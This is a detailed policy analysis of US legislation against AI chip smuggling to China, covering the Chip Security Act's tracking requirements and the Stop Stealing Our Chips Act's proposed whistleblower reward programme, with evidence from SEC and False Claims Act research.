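The bill's duties have loosened since 2025. The original version gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification. An August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year, but still required a mechanism that permitted location verification before export and made licence holders responsible for notification. By June 2026, location checks were one option among several, Commerce could decide whether to require notification, and the central requirement applied only so far as it was consistent with the department's recommendations.

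The defence bill released on 8 December 2026 takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld say the bill would set new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The June details indicate what Congress may pass, but negotiators may have changed them. They softened the accompanying MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

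The bill has gained support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a reposted news item, reported that Senate leaders would add it to their own defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text.

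### What Nvidia does voluntarily

On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control and national-security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). A company's own programmes can start sooner than a federal rule, but Nvidia can change them without asking Congress, and BIS cannot fine Nvidia just for failing to follow them. They do not cover AMD's chips, and they bind server makers and resellers only as far as their contracts with Nvidia do.

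Smugglers can opt out of voluntary checks. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. But customers choose whether to use it, and someone smuggling servers into China has no reason to switch it on.

Unlike BIS, Nvidia can stop supplying a customer on suspicion alone. But the Megaspeed allegations suggest that a private blacklist does little to stop a buyer who orders in another company's name.

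### The arguments over tracking

The industry's main objection is that the technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review* in which Foster describes the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The H100 prototype is better evidence that the basic method works, though it does not show how well the method would withstand a determined smuggler. The June text would let Commerce use inspections where the technology fell short.

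Nvidia has also warned, in chief security officer David Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), that building remote controls into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. This is a strong argument against a kill switch, but a weaker one against a signed reply to a timing message, which gives nobody control of the chip. Some risk remains, because any new software can have bugs and a central record of the world's AI chips would attract spies.

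Others worry about sales. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for passing the annual defence bill without measures that could harm the AI chip industry. Foreign customers may well dislike American inspections, and a new company with no purchasing history will find the checks harder than Microsoft will. But Huawei has struggled to make enough chips for China, so most of these customers have few alternatives for now. Tracking could even increase legal exports. Under the June text, Commerce is to consider whether it could loosen the controls for some countries if the chips had security mechanisms.

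Some critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. This is a sound objection, given how much work allegedly went into the replicas. Commerce could fix the problem by requiring surprise visits in its regulations, since nothing in the June text forbids them. Rehman also calls the deadlines far too long, but they are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

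### Which schemes would the duties catch?

| Scheme | Checks before the sale | Registry and notices | Inspections | Location checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs with an invented end user (the Zheng case) | Likely to catch it | Little needed | Little needed | Little needed |
| A front company helped by an insider (Super Micro) | Insider can get round them | Gives inspectors an address | Yes, if they test random machines | Yes, once the chips fail to reply |
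| A reseller that lies about the next owner | Sometimes | Creates a false record to investigate | Yes | Yes, if the chips must reply |
| Relabelled chips sent directly from the US (Hao Global) | Only if the US seller checks domestic buyers | Only if it covers domestic sales | No foreign site to visit | Only if the chips are set up to reply |
| A foreign data centre that rents to Chinese firms | Only if the customers are known by then | Chips appear to be in order | Only if inspectors see customer records | No, because the chips have not moved |
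| A front company ordering Huawei's dies | Yes, if the foundry checks the design | No | No | No |

The fourth row shows a likely loophole. If only exported chips needed a mechanism, a smuggler could buy servers inside the United States and ship them under false papers. Nvidia could make this harder by putting the same firmware in every chip, but American customers might not have to turn it on.

Checks after delivery can limit the damage even when they deter nobody. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years, or roughly $100 million worth a month. If it bought them at a steady rate, a location check 90 days after the first delivery could have exposed the alleged scheme after about $300 million in purchases, before Super Micro shipped most of the servers. The failed check would have had to be reported directly to BIS, since a warning sent only to Super Micro might have reached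 Liaw.

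## What would the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act do?

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a BIS programme to pay people who report chip smuggling. BIS has no such programme now, although brokers, warehouse workers and sales staff may know about a smuggling scheme long before an auditor does. A person whose information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of what the government collected. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, but it has not become law.

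The sponsors modelled the Act on the rewards programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Some of the Act's wording suits securities fraud better than smuggled servers.

### From the tip to the investigation

Suppose a warehouse supervisor in Malaysia sees workers moving 100 Nvidia servers into plain boxes. She photographs the serial numbers and a delivery note with an address in Shenzhen. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, she could report this to BIS and seek an award, even though she is not American and works outside the United States.

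US federal employees who learn of a violation as part of their job cannot receive awards under the bill. The bill also excludes individuals named on the Treasury's sanctions list, the list of people barred from exporting, or the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist. Huawei is on the Entity List, but a Huawei engineer who is not personally listed could still claim an award. Someone who took part in the smuggling could apparently claim one too, though the bill would not protect that person from prosecution.

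The supervisor's tip must also be "original information". This means that it must:

- come from her own knowledge or analysis;
- be something the Commerce Department does not know from any other source;
- not come solely from the news, a court hearing or a government report, unless she was the source;
- be voluntary, so she must come forward before an official asks her.

Analysis would qualify for an award, so an outsider could earn one by piecing together trade records or taking a chip apart. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill, gives the example of the dies that TSMC made for Huawei. A $1 billion fine against TSMC could have earned the people who discovered the violation up to $300 million. Only individuals could receive the award, so TechInsights, as a company, could not have claimed it.

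The requirement that the information be new to the department could hurt a whistleblower who tells her employer first. If the company then confessed to BIS before she went to the agency, BIS would already have the information from another source. The House version makes an exception for a whistleblower who was the original source of the information.

BIS would have to open a secure online portal within 120 days of the bill becoming law. The supervisor could report anonymously, with or without a lawyer, but BIS could require her name before paying her. To qualify for an award, she would also have to submit her information under penalty of perjury. The bill doesn't explain how an anonymous person would do that. Her lawyer could perhaps keep a signed statement on file, as lawyers do for anonymous informants in the SEC's programme.

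BIS would then have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would have to update her by day 90 and at least every 90 days after that. (Warner's office describes updates every 30 days, but the text that passed requires them every 90.) She might learn very little from these updates, because BIS could leave out anything that might compromise an investigation, including whether there was one. The investigation would have no fixed deadline.

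### How much the informant would get

The award depends on the fine that the government collects, not the value of the chips or the fine it announces. If the 100 servers cost $30 million, the maximum civil fine is $60 million, and the supervisor's prospects vary enormously with who has to pay it:

| Result of the tip | Fine collected | Possible award |
|---|---|---|
| BIS fines a large US seller $60 million | $60 million | $6 million to $18 million |
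| BIS fines a foreign reseller $60 million but can reach only $2 million | $2 million | $200,000 to $600,000 |
| US agents seize the servers, but nobody pays a fine | None | None |

The last row is odd because the bill requires the Commerce Department to set up a programme that rewards tips leading to fines or forfeiture of seized property. But the later clause on awards authorises payment only for tips that led to a fine, and calculates the award only from that fine. Under the Senate's wording, someone whose tip had led to the Operation Gatekeeper seizures but to no fine would probably have received nothing. The House version has much the same problem.

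Even a large fine would not guarantee the supervisor an award, because the bill provides only that the department "may pay" one. If it pays, it must pay at least 10%, and it sets the exact share by considering how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The bill includes no procedure for appealing a refusal. BIS could reassure informants by publishing a policy of paying everyone who qualifies, but a later administration could change it.

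House members wrote stronger terms into the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which they introduced in November 2025. An amendment of June 2026, also published by the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps most of them:

| | Senate text, May 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must BIS pay an informant who qualifies? | No | Yes |
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
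| Cases that other US agencies bring | No provision | BIS may pay for related cases |
| Several separate tips about one case | Unclear whether the 30% limit covers all awards together | The 30% limit covers all awards together |
| Joint tips | Equal shares | BIS decides the shares |
| Violations before the law takes effect | Not mentioned | Covered, if the tip comes afterwards |
| Informants on the Entity List | Excluded | Eligible |

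IAPS says the programme applies to penalties above $1 million. Both House versions have that floor, but the Senate's text doesn't. The floor would matter little in large chip cases. A fine of twice the transaction's value exceeds $1 million once the goods are worth more than $500,000, which is less than the US price of a single eight-chip B300 server. The floor would matter more if BIS settled a small case for well below the maximum.

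The provision on other agencies' cases is more important. Prosecutors often combine export charges with others, as they did in the Super Micro case. Under the Senate's text, an informant could claim a share only of fines imposed under ECRA, and not of a fine imposed solely for smuggling or fraud.

### Limits on compliance staff

The people best placed to spot a suspicious order often work in compliance, but the bill would generally deny them an award for information they obtained through that work. The restriction covers employees of an "entity" that conducts compliance checks or internal audits for the violator, senior people at an entity that handles the violator's internal processes for legal violations, and some accountants. Without it, staff might let violations accumulate and report them to the government for an award instead of fixing them.

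It is not entirely clear whether "entity" means only an outside firm or also a company's own compliance department. The SEC's rules explicitly cover both, and BIS would probably want to do the same.

Compliance staff could still receive an award in any of these situations:

- they reasonably believed that telling BIS was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm";
- they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation;
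- at least 120 days had passed since they told their supervisor, the audit committee, or the company's chief lawyer or compliance officer.

The exception for financial harm fits smuggling badly, because the main harm is to national security and the seller makes money unless it is caught. An employee could argue that a huge fine would harm the company, but BIS would have to accept that argument.

The obstruction exception is more useful. An auditor who realised that the servers in Company-1's warehouse were replicas would have good reason to think someone was obstructing an investigation, and could go to BIS at once.

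An employee with only a suspicion might have to wait 120 days after telling a supervisor before reporting to BIS, or risk losing the award. Suppose someone in Super Micro's compliance department had told a supervisor on 1 March 2025 that Company-1 looked like a front. The 120 days would have ended on 29 June. By then, according to prosecutors, at least $510 million worth of servers had already gone to China. The bill doesn't specify whether the 120 days must pass before the employee reports to BIS or only before BIS pays the award. The second reading would be much better for enforcement, because the employee could report straight away and wait for the money.

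All three exceptions also seem to cover people who broke US criminal law to get their information, whom the bill would otherwise disqualify. A hacker who broke into a reseller's email and found that the reseller was obstructing an investigation might qualify for a reward. IAPS suggests that Congress should perhaps limit the exceptions to compliance staff.

### Protection against retaliation

The bill would forbid employers to sack, demote, threaten or harass a whistleblower for making a lawful report. A whistleblower who lost her job could sue in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. Someone who knowingly made a false report would have no protection.

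The bill might not protect an employee who told only her boss. It protects a "whistleblower" who reports a violation to an employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a securities law with similar wording did not protect an employee who had complained only inside the company. The June House amendment would avoid this result by protecting people who had not gone to the department. It would also forbid employers from obstructing contact with the department, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

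The Malaysian supervisor probably couldn't rely on American law to keep her job. US courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to apply the SEC programme's protection to a Taiwanese man who had worked for Siemens in China. The chip bill expressly lets foreigners seek awards, but it does not expressly cover foreign employers.

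An informant's main protection would be secrecy. The department generally could not reveal information that might identify her, but might have to if a defendant was entitled to see the evidence. It could also share her identity with a foreign police force, with whatever assurances of confidentiality it considered appropriate. That might worry her, because in the EarthMade case an alleged conspirator seems to have felt safe telling a Malaysian official about a diversion.

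### The fund that would pay the awards

Awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund in the US Treasury. When a tip led BIS to bring a case, the resulting fine would go into the fund. BIS could spend the fund on awards and on running the programme, including investigating tips. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, BIS could also spend the fund on other export enforcement.

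If BIS collected the full $60 million in the example, it would have $42 million to $54 million left after paying the supervisor. That is equal to 22% to 28% of its budget for fiscal year 2025, which IAPS puts at $191 million. The extra money could help a bureau short of investigators, but IAPS worries that it could also encourage BIS to seek unjust fines. IAPS recommends limiting the fund to awards and the programme's basic costs.

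The Senate's text reduces this temptation a little. At the end of each fiscal year, on 30 September, any money left in the fund would go to the Treasury, except what BIS expected to need for outstanding awards. The House amendment would let the fund keep at least $100 million, a large sum by BIS's usual standards. Annual export penalties since fiscal year 2011 have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million, according to IAPS. Even if every penalty in a median year had come from a tip, the awards would have totalled less than $9 million.

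The bill provides no start-up money, so BIS would have to pay the early costs from its existing budget. IAPS thinks the fund might need a year or two to build up.

It is doubtful whether criminal fines would go into the fund. The bill gives the fund fines that the Commerce Department collects in cases it brings itself, but the Justice Department brings criminal cases. Criminal fines normally go to a separate fund for crime victims. One clause would exempt money due to the new fund from that rule, while another would exclude from the new fund any money due to the victims' fund. Each clause depends on the other, so they don't settle where a criminal fine would go. A tip that led to a criminal fine under ECRA might still qualify for an award, but BIS would probably have to pay it out of civil fines from other cases.

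### Which tips can already earn a reward?

BIS encourages people with tips about export violations to go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which offers rewards for information about money laundering and sanctions violations. As IAPS explains, a fine from BIS alone doesn't count towards a FinCEN award, because the Treasury or the Justice Department must take action. The programme also excludes export violations with no clear link to money laundering or sanctions.

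In the EarthMade case, a bank employee who revealed that managers had ignored the payments from Malaysian shipping companies might have a claim, because US banks must report suspicious transactions. A salesperson at a server maker who reported a false end user would have a weaker claim, because the United States does not have general financial sanctions against China. Selling restricted chips to an ordinary Chinese company can therefore violate export controls without violating sanctions.

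The Justice Department has several whistleblower programmes of its own. *Whistleblowers Welcomed* (Quinn and Primelo, 2026) describes a pilot for corporate crime that the department's Criminal Division launched in August 2024 to fill gaps in other programmes. The pilot pays awards from forfeited assets, not fines, and only if the forfeiture exceeds $1 million. In May 2025 the department extended it to sanctions offences and to trade and customs fraud, but did not list export-control violations separately. A tip about the false shipping papers in the Hao Global case might therefore qualify, especially since there was property to forfeit.

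The Justice Department's antitrust programme pays 15% to 30% of the money recovered, but only for crimes that affect the US Postal Service, according to Reed Smith's *The program moves from untested to success*. It began in July 2025 and paid its first award of $1 million in January 2026. In October 2026 the department announced another scheme, with $25 million for rewards. *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026) reports that it covers certain healthcare offences and fraud involving government programmes. The scheme is designed to pay informants a large part of their reward much sooner. The chip bill does not offer early payment, so an informant might wait years for a case to end and for the government to collect the fine.

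| Programme | Chip case it might cover | Chip case it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | EarthMade's payments, if a bank broke reporting rules | A false end user, if only BIS imposed a penalty |
| Justice Department corporate pilot | Hao Global's false shipping papers | Super Micro's alleged false end users, unless linked to an offence on the pilot's list |
| Justice Department antitrust programme | None | All the known cases |
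| Justice Department programme of October 2026 | None | All the known cases |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, Senate text | Super Micro, if BIS fined the company | The Singapore case, unless it led to a US fine |

The new programme would therefore fill a gap, mainly for people who know that a company has broken export rules but have no evidence of a financial crime. It would be most attractive when BIS could fine a large company. An informant who exposed a reseller with no money might do better under the Justice Department's pilot, if the government had seized the chips and the crime was on the pilot's list.

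### Where the bill stands

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025. A House version followed on 28 November 2025, according to Congress Docket's page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved two related bills at the same meeting, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). One would increase civil penalties for export violations, which could also increase whistleblower awards. The other would give the government ten years to act on a violation, so an informant's old evidence would be more likely to be useful.

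The Senate passed its own version unanimously in May. On 18 June Representative Thomas Kean, the lead sponsor in the House, offered the House version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

The programme is probably not in the defence bill that emerged on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld report three chip-related measures in the House text, and Hindustan Times names the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act as the sources of its language. The same three bills were in the Senate leaders' package in July, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Reporters could have overlooked a whistleblower programme in a bill of more than 4,000 pages, but the programme's sponsors would have had good reason to publicise it.

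The Senate's bill could become law separately from the defence bill. The House would have to pass it unchanged and send it to the president before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the House insisted on its own stronger terms, the Senate would have to vote again. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, BIS would have until 30 April 2027 to start the programme.

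## Do whistleblower rewards work, and would they work on chip smuggling?

The SEC's rewards programme, the model for the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, dates from 2011. The programme has brought the SEC plenty of good cases, and there is decent evidence that it has discouraged some accounting fraud. But the SEC mostly pursues companies that can pay their fines, and many chip smugglers can't.

### The SEC's record

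The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It awarded a little over $60 million to 48 people that year and turned down 275 others. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, there was roughly one award winner for every 300 tips, although the comparison is inexact because awards come years after tips.

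By the end of fiscal year 2023 the SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people. Cases that relied on whistleblowers had produced $6.3 billion in penalties, according to *The “Unbelievable Success” of the SEC Whistleblower Program Is Likely to Continue*, a post by TAF, which campaigns for such programmes. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of what it collects, so Grunewald infers that $2.2 billion in awards reflects between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. The $6.3 billion is compatible with his estimate if most awards were close to the maximum, or if it excludes other agencies' cases, for which the SEC can also pay.

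Some awards are large. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 after insiders revealed that it had used billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Two years later the SEC awarded three of them a total of $83 million.

Foreigners use the programme too. IAPS counts tips from more than 130 countries, and China was among the top five foreign sources in fiscal year 2025. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes a former surgeon in Brazil who reported an Indiana company, first to the company and then to the SEC. The case ended in a $30 million penalty, and the surgeon received $4.5 million.

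The awards have recently become less dependable. The SEC awarded $255 million in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), but less than a quarter of that the next year. In the last three months of 2025 it denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Whistleblowers Blog reports that awards for fiscal year 2026 had recovered to $88 million by August, but went to only 25 people. A Bloomberg investigation, which Chicago Booth quotes, found that the programme "often ignores its own rules". The SEC has to pay anyone who qualifies, but BIS would not have to under the Senate's chip bill, so its awards could vary even more.

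These totals don't show how many of the cases the SEC would have brought anyway, or how many frauds never happened because somebody feared a tip. Researchers have tried to answer both questions.

### Do rewards bring more cases, or better ones?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales investigated who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

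The SEC did not yet offer these rewards, but healthcare employees could already earn one. Healthcare fraud often cheats government insurance programmes, and under the False Claims Act a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of those in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for each industry's level of regulation and how hierarchical its companies were.

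This is good evidence that money brings employees forward, but it has weaknesses. The authors could examine only 27 employee cases in detail, so a few different outcomes in healthcare would have changed the result. The sample also includes only frauds that came to light, so it can't show whether healthcare employees exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden or just exposed them before journalists did.

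Legal protection without a reward seems to have done little. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that a 2002 law protecting whistleblowers at listed companies had any effect. That is unsurprising, since 82% of the whistleblowers who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Three whistleblowers who sued under the False Claims Act collected $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but waited five to ten years for the money.

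Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared government enforcement cases that involved a whistleblower with those that did not. They identified the whistleblower cases using 934 employee complaints, made between 2002 and 2010, and other records. Those cases ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. The predicted average penalty for a company was $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without, although the researchers cautioned that a few enormous cases can distort such averages.

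Kuvvet (2019), in *Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?*, argues that this happened, and that 11 of the 1,133 enforcement actions drive the results. In *A Response to “Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?”*, members of the original team deny that the findings depend solely on extreme cases. Kuvvet's second objection, that worse offences attract both more whistleblowers and heavier penalties, is harder to answer, because it means that whistleblowers may not be what causes the heavier penalties. Call and colleagues controlled for several measures of each offence's severity, but such controls are never complete.

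Whoever is right, this research concerns whistleblowers, not rewards. Call and colleagues say they did not set out to test any particular programme. At most, they show that an insider helps the government build a stronger case, which would be useful to BIS when the evidence is in Malaysia.

### Do rewards deter anyone?

A reward deters people if the risk that a colleague might report them keeps them from breaking the law. Wiedman and Zhu (2023) found in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* that American companies became significantly less likely to commit financial-reporting fraud after the programme began.

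*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the work. One of the measures was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's reported profit that it has not yet received or paid in cash. Abnormal accruals are those that the company's sales, cash flow and property don't explain, and they can indicate that managers are manipulating the accounts. In data from 2006 to 2014, abnormal accruals fell by about 11% after the whistleblower programme began.

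Other things changed in those years, including the end of a financial crisis, so Wiedman and Zhu made several comparisons. Abnormal accruals did not fall significantly at healthcare companies, whose employees could already earn rewards. If the crisis had caused the decline elsewhere, healthcare companies would probably have shown it too. Abnormal accruals also fell more in the United States than in Canada, and more at American companies with poor internal systems for reporting misconduct than at other American companies.

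Berger and Lee similarly compared companies that already risked whistleblower lawsuits under state false-claims laws with companies that first faced whistleblower rewards in 2011, under the SEC's programme. In the second group the probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22%, according to Radical Compliance's *Study: Whistleblower Awards Cut Fraud Risk*. Both teams had to estimate fraud from company accounts, because nobody can count undetected frauds. Still, both comparisons suggest that rewards reduce fraud by a useful amount but do not come close to eliminating it.

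The most impressive number comes from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) studied four groups of successful lawsuits under the False Claims Act. For each, he compared spending on the treatments or payments that whistleblowers called fraudulent with spending on similar care that the lawsuits did not affect. The defendants paid $1.9 billion in settlements, and Medicare saved another $18.9 billion over the next five years because suspicious billing fell.

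Nearly all of that saving comes from one of the four groups, the lawsuits over outlier payments, which Medicare makes to hospitals for unusually expensive patients. These lawsuits produced $923 million in settlements and $17.46 billion in savings, according to the study as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025). The other three groups together therefore produced about $1.4 billion in savings on nearly $1 billion in settlements, or roughly 1.5 to 1, which is a good return but far below ten to one. Medicare also tightened its rules on outlier payments in 2003, which probably explains some of the fall in spending.

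Leder-Luis measured what successful cases achieved, and he says he did not compare outcomes with and without rewards. The savings might have been similar if Medicare's own investigators had brought the same lawsuits. Wiedman and Zhu's results and Berger and Lee's are therefore better evidence that rewards themselves deter misconduct.

### What carries over to smuggling

Whistleblowers are better placed to expose chip smuggling than some financial crimes. According to a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020), they are good at exposing frauds that require false documents and many participants, but less suited to exposing insider trading, which one person can often do without leaving a paper trail. Diverting 100 servers requires both false documents and many participants. Somebody signs a false certificate, a salesperson takes the order, a freight agent books the second leg of the journey, warehouse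 workers change the boxes and engineers install machines with serial numbers on them.

Some of these people will notice something is wrong without being told. Grunewald mentions a reported case in which servers containing nearly 9,000 H100s went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Staff there might well have wondered why a pharmaceutical company needed those servers.

Suppose 20 people learn enough about a diversion to report it. If each has a 1% chance of doing so and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If each has a 5% chance, it is 64%. The decisions are not really independent, because smugglers hire people they trust and one frightened worker can frighten the rest. Still, a reward could make a report much more likely by persuading only a few people.

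Informants do not have to be senior employees. Of the 22 company insiders who describe their cases in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), 13 were lower-level employees. The anonymous tip in Singapore suggests someone was willing to report a chip deal even without the promise of an American reward.

All this is harder when the whistleblower is abroad. A warehouse worker in Malaysia probably couldn't use an American court to get her job back, and she might fear the smugglers more than unemployment. An engineer in Shenzhen faces a greater risk, because sending the US government a list of serial numbers from a Chinese data centre could lead to prosecution under China's counter-espionage law. An award would do little to make up for prison. The SEC does receive tips from China, but exposing accounting fraud is less likely to look like spying.

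The other difference is how easily the government can collect penalties. The SEC's targets are often listed companies or financial firms with assets in the United States. Even so, the SEC paid one whistleblower nothing in fiscal year 2025 because it had not collected any of the penalty, though the information had saved its staff a lot of time. This could be the normal outcome with small foreign resellers.

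The research on deterrence applies only partly to smuggling. Wiedman and Zhu found that companies reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls after the SEC's whistleblower programme began. A server maker or a large distributor might react the same way, since it has a compliance department to improve and a fine to fear, but a three-person company set up to handle one order has neither.

IAPS and Grunewald, who works there, make the main public case for the programme. Both acknowledge this problem but reply that many of the companies that matter are large and within reach. Server makers and big distributors usually have their headquarters in the United States, and foreign companies such as TSMC have American customers and assets. This is a reasonable answer when a large company broke the rules, but it doesn't help if an honest server maker sold to a reseller that lied.

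### What the warehouse supervisor stands to gain

The hypothetical supervisor in Malaysia who photographed 100 servers on their way to Shenzhen has to weigh the award against what she might lose. Reporting pays if

**q × s × C > L**

Here q is the chance that her tip leads to a fine and an award, s is her share, C is the amount BIS collects, and L is what she loses by reporting. C can't exceed the violator's wealth that BIS can reach, so a smuggler with little reachable wealth is hard to deter, and the award for exposing it is also smaller.

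Suppose she earns $15,000 a year and expects to lose three years' pay, so L is $45,000. The servers cost $30 million, and the maximum fine is $60 million.

| Amount collected | Award (10% to 30%) | Expected award if q is 5% | Value of q that would cover her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $6 million to $18 million | $300,000 to $900,000 | 0.25% to 0.75% |
| $2 million | $200,000 to $600,000 | $10,000 to $30,000 | 7.5% to 22.5% |

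If a large American seller will have to pay, she should report even if success is very unlikely. The SEC's rate of about one winner per 300 tips would nearly be enough to make reporting worthwhile, and that rate includes thousands of tips with no photographs or serial numbers. If only a reseller with $2 million will have to pay, she should report only if she is fairly confident of success. She may not know which company will have to pay, because a delivery note is little evidence of what anyone in California knew.

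The reseller can also bribe her to stay silent. In this example it makes $15 million from the diversion, so it could easily pay a $50,000 bribe to beat an expected award of $10,000 to $30,000. Matching an expected award of $300,000 to $900,000 is harder, especially if 20 people know. Paying them all would cost $6 million to $18 million, or 40% to 120% of the profit.

If rewards raised the chance of paying the full fine from 10% to 25%, diverting the chips would no longer be worth the risk for a reseller with $60 million that the government could collect, but a reseller with $2 million would still go ahead. A tip might still let agents stop that shipment or lead them to a seller that knew where the servers were going.

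Awards could reach tens of millions of dollars in the largest cases. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Senator Mike Rounds' office, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. The maximum fine on a $100 million deal is $200 million, and an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million of that if BIS could find someone able to pay the fine.

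### False tips, staged crimes and other objections

Many of the objections raised when Congress created the SEC's programme would also apply to this one. Linda Thomsen, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, called the idea that rewards would bring more reliable tips "unfounded". False or exaggerated tips are among critics' main worries, according to whistleblower.law, the site of a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in the answer. An informant who lied to BIS would risk a perjury charge, and would be paid only if BIS proved the case. The House bill would also let BIS bar people who repeatedly sent in reports that weren't credible. Dyck and colleagues found that frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare, where rewards were available, than in other industries. This is only indirect evidence, because they counted shareholders' lawsuits rather than employees'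 tips.

Someone might also stage a violation and report it for the reward. Grunewald replies that this would lose money. If the conspirators' company pays a $10 million fine, their informant gets back at most $3 million. The scheme works only if someone else pays the fine, as when a salesman tricks his employer into an illegal sale. Grunewald knows of no examples from other programmes.

The salesman is still worth guarding against. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, and it did so four times in fiscal year 2025. Under the House bill, BIS would have to consider the accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness of a tip, but not the guilt of the person who sent it. Awards would also be compulsory, so the bill as introduced would seem to entitle the organiser of a smuggling ring to at least 10% of a partner's fine. Congress could exclude organisers,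 but small participants should still be able to claim something because they often have the best evidence.

Companies worry that rewards will lead employees to go to the government instead of telling their managers. The Semiconductor Industry Association says its members already let staff report illegal diversion anonymously, though according to IAPS it has not said which members do. In fiscal year 2021, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers had tried internal channels first, which the SEC encourages by allowing larger awards for people who do. Companies that lobbied against the SEC's programme argued that it would undermine their internal systems, but research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that those companies had weaker systems than others. An internal channel is also of limited use if one of the people running the scheme sits on the board, as prosecutors allege in the Super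 Micro case.

Compliance staff might let a violation grow so they can report it for a bigger award. The bill would exclude most of them for that reason, but other employees would have the same incentive. A warehouse supervisor who waits for a second shipment of 100 servers before reporting doubles the maximum fine and therefore her maximum award.

Competition among informants is the best remedy for delay. BIS would pay only for information it did not already have, so anyone who waits may lose the whole award to a colleague. With 20 potential informants, that risk is serious. The SEC also reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal year 2025. BIS could do the same under the bill, since timeliness is one of the factors it must consider.

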